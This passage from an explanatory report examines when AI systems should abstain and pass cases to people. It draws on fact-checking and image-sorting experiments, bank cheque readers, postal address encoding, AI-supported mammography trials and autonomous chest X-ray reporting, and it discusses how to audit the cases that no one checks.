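People might fall short because they trust the AI too little or because they trust themselves too much. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how good people's own information was from the answers of participants who saw only the overall share of true statements. They compared these with the answers of participants who saw the AI's assessment to find how people combined it with their own information. Correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting distrust of the AI by 0.1, out of a possible gain of 2.2. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines the sources in the same way. The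 raw answers also show overconfidence, since 29% of the statements people called definitely false were true.

Participants gave their own evidence about 1.6 times the correct weight and the AI's assessment about 0.8 times, which can lead to wrong answers. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, the person's own evidence suggests 70%, the two sources are independent, and true and false statements are equally common. Combining the two correctly gives 37%, so the person should answer "false". With the participants' weights, the result is 56%, and the person answers "true".

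Agarwal and colleagues calculated that if the designer exaggerated the AI's assessments to make up for this, accuracy would be 74.7% as long as people took the figures at face value. Once people learned what the figures really meant, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% forecast for unexaggerated figures.

Asking people for their own probabilities first and having a program combine them with the AI's wouldn't have helped much either. The best such program reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for the policy that automates confident cases and delegates the rest.

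People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement at x = 1 than at x = 0.5. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this hardly affected the quality of people's own information.

### What happens when the AI improves

V describes people, so a designer can keep it fixed and replace the AI. The cutoffs stay at 0.33 and 0.69, but fewer of a better model's assessments fall between them. Agarwal and colleagues ran this calculation on 5,000 statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They prompted it to state a probability, whereas they had calculated GPT-4o's from the probabilities it assigned to the words "true" and "false".

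| AI model | AI decides everything | People decide everything and see the AI's assessment | Best policy | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, stated probability | 67.5% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, stated probability | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, stated probability and web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

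With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the best policy still sends about one statement in seven to a person, but it is less than half a percentage point more accurate than full automation. Most delegated statements are near the cutoffs, where the person and the AI are almost equally accurate. People get roughly a third of delegated statements wrong, so they would make 4 or 5 of the 13 errors that remain in every 100 statements.

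Comparing the second and third rows separates the effect of the better model from the effects of the change in method and the web search. Between these rows, the share delegated falls from 33.2% to 14.2%, and the gain over full automation falls from 3.2 points to 0.7. The third column shows that letting people decide everything was slightly better than full automation with GPT-4o, but would be 3.4 points worse with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search. Requiring a person to always have the final say therefore becomes a greater disadvantage as the model improves.

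These are projections, because nobody has tested people with the newer model. They assume that a person who sees 0.5 from GPT-5.6 Sol would do as well as one who saw 0.5 from GPT-4o, which may overestimate how well people would do. GPT-4o had no internet access, and participants reported using outside sources on 64% of statements, so they could often find something the AI didn't have. If a model is still unsure after searching the web, a person's search will probably find little too.

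The answer key is also a problem. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol was marked wrong and judged that the key was incorrect or ambiguous for 12 of them. If that proportion held for all its errors, the model's true error rate would be closer to 5% than 14%, and the projection could not show whether people add anything.

### When people are worse than the AI on its uncertain cases

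Delegation improved accuracy in the fact-checking experiment because people were more accurate than the AI on the cases it was unsure about. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on a harder mix of questions. They gave 1,886 questions from nine existing tests to GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and to over 420 people recruited online. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception in conversations. On the 952 questions in the main analysis, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

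Xu and colleagues then looked for a rule for sending questions to people when the AI's confidence was low. The best rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, but the study was far too small to confirm that gain. The AI still answered at least 93% of the questions under the rules they tried.

They also studied the questions on which the AI was least confident. The AI got 76 of the 122 such questions in the test portion wrong, so its confidence score identified hard questions. People answered these questions either alone or after seeing the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

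| | 46 questions the AI got right | 76 questions the AI got wrong | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43% | 19% | 28.4% |
| People who saw the AI's two likeliest answers | 61% | 25% | 38.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

(The first two columns follow from totals that the study reports.)

Sending all 122 questions to an unaided person would have lowered accuracy by about 9 points. With the AI's suggestions, people matched the AI's accuracy, but about two thirds of their improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly. On the questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19% to 25%, which wasn't a statistically significant change.

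Even a perfect rule for choosing between the AI and an unaided person would have reached 49.7% accuracy on the 122 questions, so people could have fixed less than a fifth of the AI's mistakes. The best threshold rules for delegating to unaided people reached about 39%. The combined systems were significantly better than the AI alone in a statistical model of individual answers, but not in a model of majority answers.

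On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so a confidence threshold selects cases more or less at random. Unaided people beat the AI on some kinds of low-confidence question. On 20 such factual questions, for instance, their majority answer was right 45% of the time and the AI was right 30% of the time, although individual people's answers were right only 32% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that people did well on simple factual questions they could look up. This fits the fact-checking result, where people had a search engine and the AI did not, although 20 questions is a very small sample.

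### Who should do the delegating

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, compared letting an AI choose which cases go to a person with letting people pass the cases they are unsure about to the AI. They found that only delegation by the AI beat the AI working alone.

A working-paper version gives the details. In a 2018 experiment, 449 people recruited online each sorted 100 photographs, choosing among ten classes for each one. The AI was an image classifier that gave a score to each class. It delegated a photograph when its highest score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. This is Chow's rule with a fixed abstention cost of 0.283, the average human error rate.

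| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People, who may delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI, which delegates to people | 87.0% |

The 87.0% came from a simulation. Participants sorted all 100 photographs without knowing that an AI was involved, and Fügener and colleagues paired each person's answers with the AI's afterwards. The figure therefore has the same limits as the earlier simulations on recorded decisions.

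The 10-point gain is much larger than the 1.6-point gain in the fact-checking experiment, mainly because people and this AI made different mistakes. On average, either the person or the AI was right for about 90% of the photographs, and the AI's scores were a fairly good guide to when to delegate. When Fügener and colleagues blurred the photographs in a later test, the AI's accuracy fell to 54%, but delegating to people still raised accuracy by 9 points.

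People who could delegate rarely did so, but they didn't seem to distrust the AI. In a second experiment, participants delegated only 13% of photographs without guidance. When Fügener and colleagues explained a good rule, to delegate unless certain, participants delegated 34%. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.7%, and to 77.5% when the system applied the rule automatically, but the pair still did no better than the AI alone. Participants could tell easy photographs from somewhat harder ones, but among the hard ones, their stated certainty hardly depended on how often people got the photograph right. In a third experiment, telling participants after every photograph who had been right made no difference.

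Delegating well requires ranking cases by one's own chance of error, and the image classifier did this better than the people did. Participants in the fact-checking experiment showed a similar weakness by relying too much on their own evidence when the AI's was stronger. The result could differ for an AI whose confidence is uninformative, as GPT-5-mini's was on the deception questions.

### From lay participants to experts

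None of these three studies tested experts. Fügener and colleagues deliberately chose an everyday task, arguing that results from general abilities carry over to specialised work. They also cite research in which training did little to improve people's judgment of their own knowledge. That is a reason for caution about letting experts choose which cases to delegate, but it provides little evidence about how accurate experts are on the cases they receive.

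If a specialist were right 85% of the time whatever the AI's assessment, the best system would delegate every case the AI assessed between 0.15 and 0.85, rather than between 0.33 and 0.69. Xu and colleagues note that their results could look very different with experts, particularly on the graduate-level science questions, where individual participants were right 38% of the time. In the earlier chest X-ray simulation, physicians were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the model on the X-rays it deferred, whereas Xu and colleagues' participants were about 9 points less accurate than the AI on its low-confidence questions.

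Experts may also use AI badly for a different reason. An earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and other colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's assessment about a quarter of the correct weight but didn't overrate their own reading. In the example with 20% and 70%, a radiologist would reach 59% and make the same mistake as the fact-checkers. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the opposite. If so, a hospital would gain more from teaching doctors when to believe the AI than from teaching them to doubt themselves. But the radiologists and fact-checkers also had different tasks, so comparing them doesn't establish the cause.

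Short tasks leave out other things that matter at work. Participants spent less than an hour on the fact-checking experiment, learned the correct answer after every statement and lost 35 cents if they were wrong. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. The experiment also can't show how a person's skill or attention would change after a year of seeing only the one in seven cases that are difficult for the AI.

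The method transfers to other settings more easily than the numerical results do. A hospital whose doctors already see a calibrated AI score could estimate its own V from past cases, using the score, the doctor's decision and the confirmed diagnosis for each. It could also weight a missed disease more heavily than a false alarm, because V can measure any recorded outcome that depends only on the score the doctor sees.

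## Abstention in systems in use

The records of a system in use may show how many cases it answers but not how many it gets right. The oldest systems that abstain read cheques and envelopes. Newer ones sort mammograms and chest X-rays, where the main question is whether anyone still looks at the images that the software marks as normal.

### Bank cheques

In the 1990s, banks considered an automatic cheque reader worth buying if it read half of the cheques correctly, misread less than 1%, and passed the rest to human operators. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes one of the first systems to meet that standard on a realistic mix of business and personal cheques.

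The system looks for the amount among the other numbers on the cheque, such as the date and the cheque number, and cuts each candidate into pieces that might be characters. A neural network gives each piece a penalty for every character it could be. The system discards strings that aren't valid amounts and chooses the reading with the lowest total penalty.

That penalty can't be used as a confidence score, because penalties on different cheques aren't comparable. The system therefore estimates the probability of the winning reading by comparing its penalty with those of all the valid readings of the same cheque. If "$31.00" has a penalty of 5 and the only other valid reading, "$81.00", has a penalty of 5.1, the probability of "$31.00" is about 52%. If "$81.00" has a penalty of 12 instead, the probability is 99.9%. When the probability is below the threshold, the system sends the cheque to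 an operator, which is Chow's rule with an estimated posterior.

LeCun and colleagues tested the system on 646 machine-printed business cheques. The last two columns follow from the first three.

| | Correct | Wrong | Rejected | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The banks' minimum | 50% | 1% | 49% | 51% | 2.0% |
| Previous system | 68% | 1% | 31% | 69% | 1.4% |
| New system | 82% | 1% | 17% | 83% | 1.2% |

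The better reader made about as many errors as the old one but nearly halved the operators' work. The error rate is imprecise because a rounded 1% of 646 cheques could mean four to nine errors. The test did not cover handwritten personal cheques, which a separate system read.

In 1995, this reader beat other commercial ones in an independent test run by systems integrators. NCR, which makes banking equipment, built it into its cheque-reading machines, and several US banks began using it in June 1996. LeCun and colleagues give the volume as several million cheques a day in their abstract but millions a month in their introduction. At a million cheques a day, a 1% error share would be 10,000 wrong amounts a day.

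LeCun and colleagues report no error rate from the banks or for the operators. If operators mistyped 6% of the rejected cheques, they would add about as many errors as the machine makes.

### Mail

The US Postal Service also has people read addresses that its machines cannot. According to its *Postal Operations*, an image of the envelope goes to a remote encoding centre only after every electronic way of reading the address has failed. A clerk there types what is missing, and a sorting machine prints the barcode on the envelope. The clerk often sees the part of the address that the machine read. This saves keystrokes, but the clerk may also accept a digit that the machine got wrong.

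The first centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994 and was expected to last ten years. The Salt Lake Tribune (2016) reported that USPS had 55 centres within three years, and that their clerks processed 19 billion images in 1997. The centres once employed about 32,000 clerks, according to The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' union magazine. Centres began closing in 1999. When USPS published *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center*, 50 had closed and three more were about to. Since 2014 only the Salt Lake City centre has remained open. USPS (2024) gives its recent workload.

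| | 1990s | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Centres | 55 | 1 |
| Addresses the machines can read | fewer than half | about 99% |
| Images sent to clerks per day | about 52 million (1997) | about 2.3 million |
| Staff | about 32,000 | more than 730 |

USPS attributes the rise in coverage partly to better readers and partly to a large fall in handwritten letters, which made the cases easier on average.

According to an earlier USPS staff account, a clerk had around 3.5 seconds per image and made about eight keystrokes on each. At the time, the centre had about 1,070 employees and 4.2 million images a day.

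None of these accounts gives an error rate for the clerks or the machines. A "readable" address is one for which the machine produced an answer, which may be wrong. At 99% coverage, the machines' error rate affects the system risk far more than the clerks' does. Clerks who got 10% of their addresses wrong would add 0.1 percentage points to that risk, and machines with an error rate of 0.1% would add about as much.

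### Who reads the exams marked normal in Germany

PRAIM, a study within Germany's national breast screening programme, put into practice the arrangement that Leibig and colleagues had simulated. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software came from Vara, which employed some of the researchers.

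The software classified 56.7% of exams as clearly normal and about 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest unmarked. Radiologists see the normal tag in their list of exams waiting to be read, but they see a warning on a suspicious exam only if they have first judged it normal. The software then highlights the suspicious area, and they can change their decision or keep it.

Radiologists still read every exam, including those tagged normal, so the software decided no case on its own and its coverage in the strict sense was zero. Each exam had the usual two readers, and the consensus conference decided which women to recall for more tests. An exam counted as part of the AI group if at least one reader had used the software. Only one reader had used it in 152,970 of these exams, and both had in 107,769.

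The tag changed how radiologists spent their time. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged exams and 30 seconds for unmarked ones.

| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI | Without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw count | 6.4 | 6.0 | |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7 to +30.8) |
| Women recalled, raw count | 44.5 | 38.4 | |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to +1.7) |

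After adjustment, radiologists using AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women without recalling more of them. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, made up about 0.6 of that increase. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

The warnings account for much of the gain. Radiologists changed their decision after 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings the software showed, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong because each exam had a second reader who might have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose warnings radiologists rejected had cancer.

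### How the choice of software distorted the comparison

The raw recall rate was 16% higher with AI, and the adjusted rate was 2.5% lower, so the finding on recalls depends on the adjustment. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI software, and many chose after seeing the tag. Some used the AI software to read all the exams tagged normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the others, which had a better zoom and let colleagues see each other's markings at the consensus conference.

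Exams without the normal tag made up 46.7% of the control group but 40.6% of the AI group. They had about 14 cancers per 1,000, compared with about 0.2 per 1,000 for tagged exams. Even if the AI had no effect, this difference in mix would have given the AI group about 5.9 cancers per 1,000 and the control group 6.7. A naive comparison would have made AI appear to worsen screening by 13%.

Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit during data collection and changed their analysis plan. The new method estimates each exam's chance of being in the AI group from its readers and its tag, and gives the most weight to exams that could easily have been in either group. When they tested the method on a placebo intervention, which should have no effect, it gave a difference of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to +11.6%. This is reassuring, but the interval is wide compared with the effect they report.

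The method corrects for whether an exam had the normal tag but not for how suspicious the untagged exams were. The software had rated 3.7% of untagged exams highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. If that gap remains after adjusting for the readers, it would slightly inflate the AI group's detection rate.

### Removing the second reader in Denmark and Sweden

Denmark and Sweden went a step further and let the software decide how many radiologists read an exam.

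| | Germany | Denmark | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads low-risk exams | two radiologists | one radiologist | one radiologist |
| Compared with | exams that radiologists read without the AI software | the year before | a randomly assigned control group |
| Cancers found | +17.6% | +18% | +29% |
| Reading work saved | not measured | 33.5% | 44% |

Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared screening in the Capital Region of Denmark before and after AI was introduced in November 2021. Before, two radiologists read every exam. After, one senior radiologist read the roughly two thirds of exams that the AI scored as probably normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The share of women recalled fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and the share found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%.

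However, the women screened after the change had waited 17.5% longer since their last screening, a median of 993 days compared with 845. Cancers accumulate during the wait, and if they did so in proportion to its length, the delay alone would explain nearly all of the 18% rise in detection. Its true effect is probably smaller, because some cancers cause symptoms and are diagnosed before the next screening. The cancers found with AI were also smaller on average, and recalls fell, neither of which a longer wait would explain. Still, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI on detection from that of the delay.

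Random assignment removes this problem. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in the *Lancet* in January, reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The AI scored exams from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI reduced reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

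The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They include misses by both the software and the radiologists, so their rate is close to a direct measure of the most important part of system risk. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

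AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents the trial's result as a reduction. But the confidence interval also includes an 18% increase, and the difference is about 11 women, so the trial doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers. It was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly met that target.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Roughly two thirds of the rise comes from finding more cancers at screening and one third from fewer interval cancers. The additional detections would be less valuable if some of those cancers would never have caused harm, though sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers.

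A radiologist read every exam in this trial too, so the results support replacing one of two readers on low-risk exams but can't show what would happen if nobody read those exams. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published from 2015 to 2025, similarly concludes that the evidence for replacing radiologists "has not been produced" in the wider literature. The review also says that interval-cancer results are still awaited in every trial, but MASAI's are now available.

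### Chest X-rays that nobody reads

In autonomous reporting, the software issues the report on films it is confident are normal and abstains on the rest, which radiologists read. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review, found that the software in published studies caught 97.8% of abnormal films on average and cleared 42.3% of all films. The share cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% between studies, mainly because some samples contained far more sick patients than others. In a study of more than half a million films from real-world data, the share was 54.8%.

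The error rate among the cleared films depends on how many films are abnormal, as well as on the sensitivity of 97.8%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 films are abnormal and the software clears 423. It misses about 2 abnormal films, so about 0.5% of the cleared films are wrong. If 400 are abnormal and it still clears 423, it misses about 9, or 2.1% of the cleared films.

A Dutch study shows how large the difference can get. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* tested software on 1,670 films from two medical centres, only 479 of them normal. The researchers used a conservative setting and the vendor's recommended setting. The third and fourth columns are calculated from the published counts.

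| Setting | Films marked normal | Of those, actually abnormal | Share of abnormal films caught | Total workload saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 314 (18.8%) | 60 (19%) | 95% | 15.1% |
| Vendor's default | 753 (45.1%) | 311 (41%) | 74% | 36.2% |

At the conservative setting, the software caught 95% of the abnormal films, but 60 of the films it marked normal, or 19%, were abnormal. Some of those 60 may show findings that need no treatment, so the rate of dangerous mistakes may be lower than 19%. Still, a hospital that looked only at the 95% would badly underestimate how often a film marked normal is abnormal. The workload figures are projections, because the study didn't remove any films from the radiologists' reading lists.

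Radiologists also miss some of the abnormal films that the software passes on to them. Their sensitivity ranges from 53.6% to 95.5% in the review, depending on their experience and the kind of disease. An abnormal film gets the right report only if the software passes it on and the radiologist then recognizes the problem. If the software has a sensitivity of 97.8% and the radiologist has a sensitivity of 80% on the films passed on, together they catch 78% of abnormal films. Clearing films automatically can therefore only lower the number of abnormal films found, unless the time saved makes radiologists more accurate on the remaining films.

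### Checking the answers that nobody reads

When a machine abstains, a person's answer is recorded and can be compared with the machine's best guess. If the machine answers and nobody checks, the only record is its own answer. A bank that compared its cheque reader's output with its own database would therefore find perfect agreement on unchecked cheques, including any the reader had misread.

Mistakes then come to light only if something later contradicts them, and how likely that is depends on the kind of case. A letter carrier may notice an envelope for a street on the other side of town. A customer will probably complain about losing $90 but may not mention gaining it. A missed breast cancer often shows up within a few years, and screening programmes can trace it back to the exam. A patient with a missed nodule on a chest X-ray may have no later appointment where someone would find it.

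In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the exams tagged normal. Reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0% compared with the control group, and the radiologists would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI. The only cancers lost would have been the 20, out of 1,679, that radiologists in the AI group found among the tagged exams.

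But those 20 cancers are known only because radiologists read the exams. The true number may be higher, because the study hadn't yet followed the women long enough to count cancers that both readers missed. If a programme stopped reading tagged exams, screening would find no cancers among them, whether the software was getting better or worse.

The usual remedy is to have people read a random sample of the answered cases, but this takes many readings when errors are rare. Radiologists in the two PRAIM groups found 45 cancers among 262,055 tagged exams, or about one in 5,800. A 1% sample would be about 2,600 exams and would contain, on average, 0.45 cancers that a radiologist could find. If the software's miss rate doubled, the average would rise to 0.9, and the audit would still find none about 40% of the time. A 10% sample would contain, on average, 4.5 cancers at the original miss rate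 and 9 if the rate doubled, which is enough of a difference to raise suspicion. Reading that sample once would take roughly 280 hours at PRAIM's average of 39 seconds per tagged exam.

The auditors also shouldn't know what the machine answered. PRAIM's control group accidentally tests this, because the software scored those exams too but showed its results only to radiologists using it. Among exams the software tagged normal, radiologists found 0.23 cancers per 1,000 in the control group and 0.13 in the AI group. They may have looked less carefully at exams already marked normal, but they recalled slightly more of the women with these exams in the AI group (1.2% against 1.1%), which is evidence against that explanation. With so few cancers, chance alone would produce a detection gap this large about one time in fifteen, and the two groups weren't assigned at random.

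A hospital can also run the software silently, with no influence on care, before relying on it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes such a run of Google's mammography system on 9,266 cases at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service. The live data differed enough from the earlier data that the thresholds needed resetting, but the mismatch harmed nobody because radiologists were still making every decision.

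Autonomous reporting would need a similar check for as long as it ran, and someone responsible for acting on the results. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which examines the idea for the UK, lists both as unresolved. It calls for robust monitoring after the software goes on sale and notes that there is no accountability framework for the software's errors. If the software cleared a film that showed a tumour, no radiologist would have signed the report.
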